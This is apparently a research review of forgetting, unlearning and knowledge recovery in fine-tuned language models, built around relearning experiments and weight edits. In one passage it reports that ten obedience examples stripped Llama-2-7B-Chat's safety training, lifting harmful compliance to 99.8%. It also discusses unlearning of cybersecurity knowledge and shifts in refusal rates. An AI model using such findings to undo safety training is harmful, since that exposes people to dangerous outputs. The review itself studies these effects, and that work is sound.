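In machine unlearning, developers try to remove particular information from a model while keeping the rest. The removed information often returns after further training. Some researchers have proposed that removal lasts longer if it moves the weights further from their original values.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested whether distance predicts how much of the information returns. They compared it with a score for where in the network the change falls. The score rates each weight by its size and by how active its input is on the text to be removed, relative to the text to be kept. It then does the reverse for the text to be kept:

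score = cos(F, ΔW²) − cos(R, ΔW²)

F and R are the two sets of ratings, and ΔW² is the squared change in each weight. The score is high when the largest changes are in weights that matter mainly for the unwanted text. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so doubling the update doesn't change the score.

Across 30 models that had gone through unlearning, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of information that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. The negative correlations mean that less information tended to return in models with higher values. One of the five unlearning methods was the researchers' own and followed the same principle as the score, so they repeated the analysis without it. The correlations were then −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance.

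In Llama-3.2-3B, one method that sets selected weights to zero moved the weights a distance of 192, and the measure of recoverable text later rose by 0.26. Another method of this kind moved them only 162, and the measure rose by 0.10. General ability was slightly lower with the second method (0.56 compared with 0.59), which may explain a little of the smaller rise.

Adding random noise to a 14-billion-weight model gave an even clearer result. The noise moved the weights about 90% as far as the researchers' unlearning method did. Accuracy on questions about cybersecurity, the knowledge they were trying to remove, was 58% for the reference model, 56% after adding noise and 43% after unlearning. Most of the unwanted knowledge therefore survived a very large random change to the weights.

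The score separates targeted changes from diffuse ones much better than it ranks diffuse changes against one another. Ordinary fine-tuning usually makes diffuse changes, so the score might predict accidental forgetting poorly. The noise result is more directly relevant because it shows that the weights can move far even when little is forgotten.

### How both explanations can hold

The weights determine the outputs, so explaining forgetting by changes in the outputs doesn't replace explaining it by changes in the weights. For small updates, Luo, Wang and colleagues connect the two by applying the second-order formula from the curvature argument to the KL divergence on old inputs. The distance the weights move doesn't include the direction of the update. Xie and Alanwar compared equally large changes to different layers and showed how much the placement of a change can matter.

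Distance can therefore limit forgetting without predicting it well. A small enough update must be safe, but a large one may or may not be. On a graph of forgetting against distance, the models would be scattered below a rising curve instead of lying along it. The weak relationship in the digit experiment is consistent with this. But some of those networks forgot despite moving only a little, so an update that is small by ordinary standards isn't always small enough to prevent forgetting.

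The formula may also explain why KL divergence on new inputs sometimes works. When the old and new tasks depend on the same directions in the weights, changing the new outputs also changes the old ones, as Awasthi and colleagues' theorem describes. In the digit network, both tasks used the same layers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps that changed the digit outputs more also tended to point in directions that made clothing recognition worse. If two tasks share few directions, the new outputs could change a lot with little effect on the old ones.

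Among similar training runs, the size of the weight change may still be a reasonable guide to how much is forgotten. *RAFT* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning of the SmolLM3-3B model with a method that refines the training data and keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With this method, the weights moved by an average of 4.6%, compared with 5.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model kept more of its general abilities. But the method also changed the answers the model was trained on, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the new answers or the smaller weight change reduced forgetting.

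Luo, Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening on the weights. After each visual task, they identified the weights that had moved most and penalised changes to them during later tasks. Final accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.3%, and KL divergence on old tasks was much lower. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. All the models had learned the new tasks about equally well, so the benefit came from protecting the weights that had moved most.

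The form of the penalty mattered almost as much. The successful version penalised the absolute size of each change, which keeps most of the protected weights very close to their old values. Penalising the squared change instead allows small changes in many weights. With the same weights protected, it gave a final accuracy of only 57.4%.

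## Does lost knowledge return after brief retraining?

Retraining experiments suggest that a model often still stores answers it has stopped giving. In some experiments, nearly all the lost answers come back, while in others the model has only a small advantage over one learning them for the first time. Few of these experiments compared fine-tuning updates of different sizes or ranks, so they provide much stronger evidence that knowledge survives than that small or low-rank updates preserve it.

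### How a relearning test works

A well-controlled relearning test has four steps:

1. Take a model that knows a set of old facts and fine-tune it until it stops recalling them.
2. Retrain it briefly on some of the old facts.
3. Test it on old facts that the retraining left out.
4. Retrain and test a similar model that never knew the old facts.

If a model is tested on the same facts it was retrained on, it might have learned them again. Testing on held-out facts rules this out, but retraining can also teach something general that helps with those facts. For example, a few hundred French verb endings teach the pattern, so a model that had never seen French would also do well on the remaining verbs after the same retraining. Only the difference between the two models' scores is then evidence that knowledge survived. Arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of invented people, have no pattern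 to learn, so a model that had never seen them before should score close to zero on the held-out ones.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of unconditional obedience, and the share of harmful benchmark requests it complied with rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then trained it on ten refusals that the original model had written, none of them from the benchmark, and the share fell to 0.8%. But a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten clear examples, so this recovery is weak evidence that the original safety training had survived.

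Researchers can also retrain a model on the same facts it lost and measure how quickly it relearns them. Because this retraining contains the answers, the model's speed has to be compared with that of a model that never learned the facts. Zhou found a relearning saving of about 18%, using two controls. One control model saw the same names and answers without the links between them, and the other learned a wrong answer to each question. Zhou rotated the 576 invented facts through the learned and control roles so that differences in their difficulty would cancel out.

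On average, the model that had learned a wrong answer then learned the right one no faster than the model that had learned no answer. So the faster relearning seems to come from the earlier link between the question and the right answer, rather than from practice with the question alone.

But the forgetting in this experiment was only partial. When relearning began, the odds of the correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high in the model that had once learned it. Its advantage in relearning remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start. Zhou also tried to produce deeper forgetting by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This nearly closed the gap, but perplexity on the new training text rose to about 1,900, which means the model had practically stopped working.

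The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues seemed to lose their first language completely. After one model switched from German to French, its accuracy at predicting German text from speech fell to 25.9%, about the same as with randomly shuffled input (25.4%). The models still relearned their first language faster than models that had started with a related language learned it, so general experience with similar sounds doesn't explain the whole advantage. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on the language removed a significant part of the advantage.

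Neither experiment tests whether small or low-rank updates explain why pretrained knowledge survives. Zhou applied the same full fine-tuning to every model in the comparison, and Plantinga and colleagues tracked changes in the models' internal representations, not the size or rank of the weight changes.

### Recovering facts about invented people

The clearest recovery comes from the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They gave each invented person six attributes, including a birth city picked at random from a list of 200, a university from 300 and a major from 100. A model that had lost these attributes would guess each one correctly no more than about 1% of the time.

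After the first 150 steps of training on new people, retraining for one pass on half of the old questions restored nearly 100% accuracy on the other half. After all 62,500 steps, the same retraining restored about 96%. On this measure, the steps after the early collapse caused only about four percentage points of accuracy loss that retraining couldn't reverse.

The retraining was brief only compared with the original training. One pass through half of the questions takes at least 3,000 steps at the batch size used for the other fine-tuning, or about 5% of the steps originally used to teach the model the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a handful of old examples would be enough to restore the lost knowledge.

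Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions of weight updates from different stages of training. For each update, they kept the singular vectors that accounted for 99% of its variance, then measured the average angle between one update's vectors and the space spanned by the other's. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training, which the researchers interpreted as undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers.

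Small angles are hard to interpret without knowing the rank of the updates. The model's internal representations have 768 dimensions, and if an update spans 700 of them, a random vector is only about 17 degrees from the update's subspace. Two high-rank updates can therefore seem to share a subspace just because each spans most of the dimensions.

To explain how knowledge could survive, the researchers prove a theorem about stacked linear layers. It assumes that WᵀΔW = 0, in which case, for any input x,

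(Wx)ᵀ(ΔWx) = xᵀWᵀΔWx = 0

The change in a layer's output is then at right angles to the old output, which remains in the sum and might be recoverable. But if W is a square matrix of full rank, the condition holds only when ΔW is zero, so in most trained matrices it can hold only approximately. The angles also don't test the condition directly, because the large ones were between the early and late phases of training on the new people, while the theorem concerns the angle between the update and the old weights.

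The theorem also assumes that the update is small. Zheng and colleagues justify this by citing the low learning rates common in language models, but they didn't measure the update's size. Their learning rate was 0.000005, and each step changes a weight by roughly that much at most, so the first 150 steps can move a weight by no more than about 0.00075. That is under 4% of a typical weight of around 0.02.

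The early update must therefore have been small, and the knowledge survived it. Yet this small update lowered accuracy by 90 points, so its size can't have protected the model's behaviour. By the end of training, the same calculation gives a maximum change of 0.3 per weight. The final update could therefore have been small or large, and the 96% recovery is little evidence of which.

### Freezing the lower layers

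Zheng and colleagues tried freezing the bottom layers because the early and late updates differed most there. The table compares this with other ways of preserving the old answers, all without retraining afterwards.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Curvature-weighted penalty | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early update | 22.6% | 99.4% |
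| Freezing the bottom 7 layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in 20% of the old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The curvature-weighted penalty, an older method related to the one Sliwa and colleagues used with LoRA, had little effect here, and making it ten times stronger lowered accuracy on both the old and the new questions. Freezing worked much better, but the model still failed on more than half of the old questions, even though retraining had shown that it retained nearly all the answers.

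Freezing layers limits which weights, and how many, the update can change. The size and rank of the changes in the remaining layers can still vary, so the improvement could have more than one cause. Freezing also doesn't always help. Kalajdzievski found more forgetting than expected when training only the top three layers of a chat model.

The best number of layers to freeze depended on how much the model had to learn. With six layers frozen, the ten obedience examples raised compliance with harmful requests to only 1.2%, compared with 99.8% without freezing. In a test of updating facts in successive batches, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

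### A shift that hides old facts

Palit and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism for the sudden loss and partial return of old facts. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For every attribute, they split the possible answers in half and gave each group a different half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

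Recall of the first group fell to 12%. But among only the answers in that group's half, the model still ranked the correct one first for 86% of the facts. Most of the errors therefore came from ranking answers in the new half above the correct old one.

A smaller model with two weight matrices shows how this can happen. Each fact i has a key, a list of numbers that represents its subject:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

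Here μ is a pattern that all the keys share, eᵢ is a random pattern specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and the second matrix scores the possible answers.

When training corrects a new fact, it also moves the hidden state of each old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Because the random parts nearly cancel, this overlap is about α for every pair, and so

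rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together and their relative positions barely change. If the new answers all come from one half, the errors point the same way and their average is large. If the answers come from both halves, the errors mostly cancel, and the model forgets slowly instead of collapsing.

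The common shift also happens much faster than individual facts are learned. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, whatever the new facts have in common affects every hidden state with a weight of 0.5. The error on a single fact affects that fact's hidden state with a weight of 1/128, which is 64 times smaller.

### Why recall can return without old data

Normalisation explains why the collapse can reverse. Suppose the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact has length 1, and the shared shift grows from 0 to 2. The total length becomes √5, so rescaling shrinks the specific part to about 45% of its former strength. Early in training this helps with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, the shift gets in the way, and training reduces it. Palit and colleagues derive an equation for this in which

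growth of the shift ∝ σγ_shared − sγ_specific

Here s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the specific part. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding part of the hidden state favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. At first γ_shared is positive and γ_specific is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. Later γ_shared is close to zero and γ_specific is positive, so the shift shrinks. In a version of the model without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

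In a transformer that also had feed-forward layers, recall of the old facts fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75% while the model trained only on new people. The training data contained none of the old facts, so the recovery can't be new learning, and this test needs no comparison model. The shift also suggests why retraining on some old facts can restore others. In the two-matrix model, including 16 of the 128 old facts in every fine-tuning batch raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, because the repeated facts counteracted the shift.

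The same repetition raised final recall only from 54% to 62%. The remaining loss comes from slow changes that differ from fact to fact, which Palit and colleagues call erosion. For a key with d numbers, the typical size of these changes is approximately

√((1 − α)/d) × ‖ΔW⊥‖

where ‖ΔW⊥‖ is the Frobenius norm of the first matrix's update, leaving out the part that acts on the shared pattern. With d = 128 and α = 0.5, this is one sixteenth of the norm.

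In this formula, halving that part of the update halves the erosion. Rank does not affect the erosion, because a random key picks up the same share of the squared norm on average, however many directions the update has. The common shift comes from a rank-1 part of the update. In this simplified model, a very low-rank change therefore causes the sudden collapse, while a small Frobenius norm protects the old facts from lasting damage.

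### A real language model recovers only in some cases

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on new facts. They tested it on 422 real facts, 87% of which it recalled before fine-tuning. In one run, the new facts were the employers, cities, citizenships and languages of 250 invented people, all assigned at random. In another, they were the manufacturers of real but little-known products. No new answer began with the same token as an answer to any of the 422 test facts.

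| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 100% |

When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts recovered as the model learned the new ones, then slowly declined. When they were about products, recall of old facts kept falling. The researchers' explanation is that a person's employer can't be inferred from an invented name, so the shared shift stops helping once the model favours the right group of answers. The kind of product does give some clue to its manufacturer, so the shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never reverses it.

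The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, such as the number of possible answers (66 for the invented people and 407 for the products), and the experiment used only one model. At step 400, the version trained on the invented people had regained only 10 of the 59 points it had lost. It still recalled fewer old facts than the version trained on the products, which never recovered.

Recall can also rise for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge. Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps of both runs. For the newly recalled facts, the model had already given the correct answer a higher probability than the other possible answers, but had given a still higher probability to some continuation that wasn't an answer. Training on documents full of facts corrected this. A relearning test could produce the same kind of improvement, which is another reason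 to use a comparison model.

Palit and colleagues found that the strongest direction held about 15% of the energy of a typical update in OLMo 2, which implies a stable rank of about 7. They didn't fine-tune the model with updates of different sizes or ranks to see how much knowledge survived. Their closest test varied the learning rate in the small transformers, where higher rates made the collapse deeper. Learning rate affects the path of training as well as the size of the update, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

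### Traces of facts learned one at a time

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for old facts in a model's probabilities instead of retraining it. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a fictional metal melts when it gets cold. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA update and merged it into the weights before teaching the next. Some models saw each fact as the same statement in two formats, while others saw 24 varied examples of it, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After all twenty facts, the models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples.

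The researchers also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that sentence. They calculated how much of the original gain remained:

share remaining = (final value − value before learning) / (value just after learning − value before learning)

In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, yet it kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gained from learning that fact. For example, 69% of the gain would remain if learning raised the log-probability from −40 to −10 and it later fell to −19.3. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones in the answers without removing all trace of them, much as the common shift favours new answers.

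This is weaker evidence than a successful recovery. The calculation compares each sentence's probability with its probability in the original model, not with that of a similar sentence the model never learned. Twenty rounds of training on short invented statements might make any similar statement more probable, and the calculation would count this increase as retention. Zhou avoided the problem by comparing the correct answer only with the seven other possible answers to the same question. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

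In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, using either kind of training at each stage. The model's accuracy on questions about the first fact, shown in the table, depended much more on how it learned the later facts than on how it had learned the first.

| Training on the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
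| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The size of the updates may explain part of this difference. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 steps on one repeated statement changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. Recall of older facts was therefore better after the smaller updates, as the explanation predicts, but the training text also differed.

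The results on rank are evidence against the low-rank explanation. The researchers compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning and report that, with both methods, recall of earlier facts depended on the data used to teach the later ones. They tracked the log-probabilities only in the LoRA models, so it is unknown whether full fine-tuning would have left weaker traces. Each LoRA update had a rank of at most 16, but the twenty merged updates could have a combined rank of up to 320.

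Making the low-rank updates overlap less didn't clearly help either. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that reduced the average overlap between the input directions of successive updates from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the harder questions about earlier facts, accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The overlap was close to zero even without the penalty, so most of the forgetting must have had another cause. To test whether that cause was the size of the updates, one could scale the updates from repeated statements down to the size of those from varied examples and then ask the same questions.

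## Can lost abilities be restored by editing the weights instead of retraining?

Editing the weights avoids the risk that retraining teaches the model something new, and it tests the explanation more specifically. If the damage from fine-tuning is confined to one part of the weight update ΔW, removing that part should restore the old abilities without any old data.

A useful edit must also keep the new skill, so it can't remove all of ΔW. If it works, an edit that puts back less of the old model gives stronger evidence that the fine-tuned model still held the old knowledge. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each update, which takes only about 8,200 numbers to specify for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. An edit that undoes most of the update puts back most of the pretrained weights, so its success shows only that the damage can be separated from the new skill.

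### Mixing the old and new weights

Keeping only a fraction t of the update, as Huang and colleagues did, amounts to averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues introduced this edit in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022) to make fine-tuned image models more robust. Their standard setting was an even mix (t = 0.5). The method still works in some recent models. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an even mix raised an image model's score on an unfamiliar collection of birds from 71.6 to 82.3, while its score on the birds used in fine-tuning stayed about the same (91.5 compared with 91.1).

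Mixing the old and new weights can also test the curvature argument. If its formula holds all the way from the old weights to the new ones, keeping a fraction t of the update leaves t² of the forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tried several fractions on Qwen2.5-0.5B after training it on Korean text with 1% of older data mixed in. The table compares the share of forgetting they removed with the predicted share, 1 − t².

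| Fraction of the update kept | Forgetting removed, predicted | Forgetting removed, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 81% |

The formula predicts these results well, although they come from a single checkpoint. But the even mix also erased 30% of what the model had learned about Korean, and setting t = 0.95 still erased 1%.

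Mixing can also fail completely. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-1B, a small open language model, to predict which product a customer would review next. Within the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps, the model's average score on eight text benchmarks fell to about the level of guessing. After training, no mixing ratio gave good scores on both product prediction and the text benchmarks.

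Verma and colleagues then averaged the model's weights with the pretrained weights during training, whenever the model's weights had moved beyond a set distance. This preserved a substantial part of both abilities and worked better than averaging at fixed intervals. Good solutions therefore existed closer to the pretrained weights, but averaging once after ordinary training could not reach them because the weights had moved too far.

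Intervening during training doesn't always help much. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) fine-tunes OPT-1.3b, another open language model, on Wikipedia text and compares mixing against constraints on training. At equal forgetting, the main constraints lowered the loss on the new text by only 0.006–0.008 more than mixing did. With three runs per method, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

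### Removing the weak directions

Mixing weakens every direction of the update equally. In "Spectral Unforgetting", Abro and Tahir instead try to separate a low-rank signal, which carries the new skill, from noise that builds up during training. They edit each weight matrix in four steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the fine-tuned one and compute the singular values of the difference.
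2. Take the median singular value. If only a few directions carry signal, the median comes from the noise and gives an estimate of its size.
3. Multiply the median by a constant that depends on the matrix's shape, which is 2.858 for a square matrix. This is the cutoff.
4. Set every singular value below the cutoff to zero and add what is left of the update to the pretrained matrix.

The constant comes from random matrix theory. In an n × n matrix of independent random numbers with typical size σ, the strongest direction has a strength of about 2σ√n. The cutoff is slightly higher, at (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.31σ√n. For large matrices, this is the cutoff that recovers a low-rank signal with the smallest expected squared error.

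The invented 4096 × 4096 update from earlier has one useful direction of strength 1 and random changes of typical size 0.001. The cutoff is about 0.15, so the edit keeps the useful direction and removes the other 4,095.

Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, including medical questions, logic puzzles and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested each of the 14 fine-tuned models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 percentage points and 55 rose by at least 3. The table shows accuracy (%) for the Qwen model trained on medical questions, which had the largest single drop.

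| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Weak directions removed | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (new task) | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Trivia | 47.7 | 36.7 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Everyday scenes | 50.6 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 87.9 |

Both edits restored most of the lost mathematics accuracy without lowering the medical score. Some of these score changes probably reflect how the model answers rather than its knowledge. The 37-point gain in everyday common sense may have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form, since medical questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much common sense. The collapse in mathematics could likewise mean that the model stopped writing out its working, in which case the edits restored that step rather than any lost arithmetic ability.

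The next table averages the results over all 14 models. It includes FAPM, an edit that resets 90% of the individual weights. FAPM chooses them by the size of their change, both absolute and relative to their pretrained values.

| Edit | Lost accuracy regained | Gains on other tests kept | New-task score, relative to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weak directions | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
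| Even mix | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

The last column makes the edits look better than they are, because it counts accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. For example, training on logic puzzles raised Llama's accuracy from 48.6% to 68.0%. Removing the weak directions lowered it to 60.4%, which preserves 89% of the fine-tuned score but only 61% of the improvement.

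The better edit also depended on the model. By Abro and Tahir's measure of overall balance, removing weak directions was better in six of the seven Qwen models and tied with the even mix in the other. Among the Llama models, the even mix was better in four, removing weak directions was better in one, and the two edits tied in two.

### Failures of the signal-and-noise model

In some cases, the edited model did worse than both the pretrained and the fine-tuned one. After training on logic puzzles, Qwen scored 47.1% on trivia, about the same as before. Removing the weak directions from the update cut this to 28.9%, so they must have been offsetting damage from the strong directions that the edit kept.

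The edit had a similar problem with refusals of harmful requests. In one case, Qwen's refusal rate had fallen from 96% to 81%, and the edit raised it to 94.5%. But where medical training had raised the rate from 95% to 99.5%, the edit lowered it to 91.5%.

It is also unclear whether the edit works because it removes noise or because it makes the update smaller. In the Qwen model trained on pronoun questions, the edit left the update with only 31% of its original Frobenius norm. Abro and Tahir therefore repeated the edit with a lower cutoff, which kept half the norm, and compared the result with the even mix.

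| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Strongest directions only, half the norm | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 93.0% | 57.1% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| School science | 86.4% | 63.1% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| Everyday scenes | 50.6% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 60.9% |

In this model, the even mix restored the lost abilities at least as well as keeping only the strong directions, even though it left the weak directions in the update. Keeping only the strong directions mainly helped preserve the improvement on everyday scenes. Shrinking the update can therefore explain the recovery, and the update's concentration in a few strong directions explains why so much of the fine-tuning gain survived.

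The gain also depended on which matrices were edited. Editing only the feed-forward matrices of this model raised mathematics accuracy to 89.2%, while editing only the attention matrices raised it to 58.5%, barely above the fine-tuned score.

The signal-and-noise model can't explain forgetting after LoRA. A rank-16 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4,080 singular values of zero, so the median and the cutoff are both zero and the edit removes nothing. LoRA models still forget. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced that forgetting by weakening strong directions, the opposite of what Abro and Tahir do.

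Other edits have had mixed results on LoRA models. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied FAPM to Qwen2.5-7B. Training the model to classify legal clauses had cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from 39.3% to 3.6%, and FAPM raised it to 28.5%. But Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.9% to zero after training on any of three tasks, and FAPM recovered none of it. Tang and colleagues raised its score to 8–11% by adding a small network developed using labelled general examples, so some of the gain may be new learning. The same uncertainty applies to the method in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which copies a small set of weights between related models but then needs some fine-tuning to make them work together.

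### Damage to words the new data never uses

Han and colleagues found forgetting that a targeted edit could hardly reverse. They trained language models on text from a new domain, usually Korean, and traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings. These are the rows of numbers, one per token, that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The score for token t is the product of its row wₜ and the model's internal state h. When t isn't the correct next token, the gradient for its row is

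pₜh

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to t. Every training step therefore lowers the scores of tokens that never appear in the new text, and no step raises them.

These gradients are tiny, but the Adam optimiser largely cancels out differences in gradient size. For a steady gradient g, each step is about

learning rate × g/(|g| + ε)

With the default ε of 0.00000001, a gradient of 0.000001 moves a weight by 99% of the learning rate, almost as far as a gradient a thousand times larger. After training on Korean, the rows for absent tokens had moved 2.5 to 3.9 times as far as the rows for common tokens. A single direction held 66–81% of the energy of this movement.

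Han and colleagues prevented most of this drift by raising ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only. The same tiny gradient then moves a weight by 1% of the learning rate, while a gradient of 0.001 still moves it by 91% of the learning rate. They tested eight models with up to 12 billion weights. In seven of them, the change removed 39–68% of the forgetting with no clear loss of new learning. The eighth became unstable at its best learning rate.

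There is also direct evidence that LoRA benefits from leaving the output embeddings frozen. Training them in a LoRA run on Qwen2.5-0.5B increased forgetting 23-fold. But freezing them isn't enough to prevent forgetting at the high learning rates common with LoRA. When Han and colleagues froze the output embeddings of TinyLlama-1.1B and trained everything else, the loss on old text rose by 5.13, compared with 0.06 when they used LoRA.

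### Why removing the drift afterwards fails

Most of the drift is in one direction, which can be removed after training. Han and colleagues tried removing different fractions of it from the rows of absent tokens in three models trained on Korean, but this reversed at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Removing the whole direction undid between 8% and 134% of the new learning, where a figure above 100% means that the model predicts Korean worse than it did before training. Editing earlier checkpoints of one model didn't help either.

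Next they did the reverse, keeping the shared direction and removing the rest of the change to those rows. Forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, while the models kept at least 98% of their new learning. Han and colleagues conclude that the shared drift helps the model predict Korean by making other tokens less likely, and that the smaller changes compensate for the drift's effect on old text. On this account, removing the smaller changes exposes the damage from the drift, whereas they have nothing to offset if the drift is removed instead.

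It isn't clear why training on Korean would produce this compensation, since the training doesn't reward predicting English well. Other layers may also have adapted to the drifting embeddings. Preventing the drift changes how those layers train, but removing it later doesn't change them. Han and colleagues looked for this adaptation in the model's internal states, but the result fell short of the threshold they had set in advance.

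Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested another simple repair, which adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score regardless of context. Most of the 14 pairs of models tested consisted of a base model and a version trained further on instructions, mathematics or code. The repair recovered less than 10% of the increase in loss on web text. When the confidence of the predictions was adjusted as well, recovery rose to at most 36%, but only to about 1% in the mathematics models. The same repair recovered 29% in a simulation of random damage, so even the better results don't show that a fixed bias caused the forgetting. Most of the increase in loss seems to depend on context.

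### Comparing the two results

Abro and Tahir recovered 81% of lost accuracy, while Han and colleagues reversed at most 4.6% of forgetting. Their very different edits help explain the gap. Abro and Tahir removed weak directions from almost every matrix. Han and colleagues removed one strong direction from some rows of a single matrix and left the damage elsewhere in place. When they halved the whole update in a similar Korean-trained model, they removed 81% of the forgetting.

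The damage was also in different places because the training data differed. Abro and Tahir trained on English tasks, which were much closer to the models' original data, so the output embeddings are less likely to have drifted in the same way. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions, freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28–45% of the forgetting, while freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% in the two models that keep separate input and output embeddings. This agrees with Abro and Tahir's finding that most of the recoverable damage was in the feed-forward matrices.

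The Korean runs used learning rates three to ten times higher, which probably moved the weights further. The measurements also differ. A benchmark score can recover once the model answers in the right format again, but the loss on old text falls only if the model predicts that text better.

Neither group tested its edit on models trained the way the other group's were. Removing the weak directions from a model trained on Korean would be a particularly useful test, because Han and colleagues' results suggest that removing them from the output embeddings could make forgetting worse.

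## When does training overwrite stored knowledge?

Fine-tuning can overwrite old knowledge if it lasts long enough or uses a high enough learning rate. Two groups have shown this by briefly retraining models whose old abilities had collapsed. The retraining restored those abilities after mild fine-tuning but not after heavy fine-tuning. Most other studies of heavy fine-tuning report only how far scores fell.

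### Fast suppression and slow drift

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what their networks had learned. The grammar has 24 symbols, each of which can expand into any of six pairs of symbols. After four rounds of expansion, one symbol becomes a sequence of 16 tokens. A transformer with 12.6 million weights learned to predict the next token in these sequences over a million training steps. The researchers then fine-tuned it for up to ten million more steps on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The new data introduced no new rules and did not contradict the omitted ones.

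The share of deleted rules in the sequences the network generated soon fell from about half to almost zero, starting with the rules at the lowest level of the grammar. Each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

The network could still interpret deleted rules in its input for far longer. To test this, the researchers replaced a kept rule with a deleted one that had the same meaning and compared the network's internal states. The states stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more steps before diverging.

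The two processes depend differently on the learning rate, η. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly η. If every step pushes the weight the same way, it moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel, and it moves only about η√t. To move a distance d therefore takes about

- d/η steps under a steady push
- (d/η)² steps under random pushes

In runs at three learning rates, the old behaviour was lost at a rate proportional to the learning rate, while the internal representations were lost at a rate proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore slow the loss of behaviour tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold. At a low learning rate, training can change a model's behaviour long before it damages the stored knowledge.

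The researchers checked that random pushes were responsible by changing the loss to ignore tokens to which the network already gave very low probability. Training then stopped pushing the deleted rules down, but the internal representations decayed just as before.

These results support the explanation's claim about update size. At every learning rate, the representations began to fail when the weights had moved about the same distance from their pretrained values. A strong enough penalty on that distance kept the representations intact for the whole run and still allowed the network to drop the old behaviour. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made the representations fail sooner.

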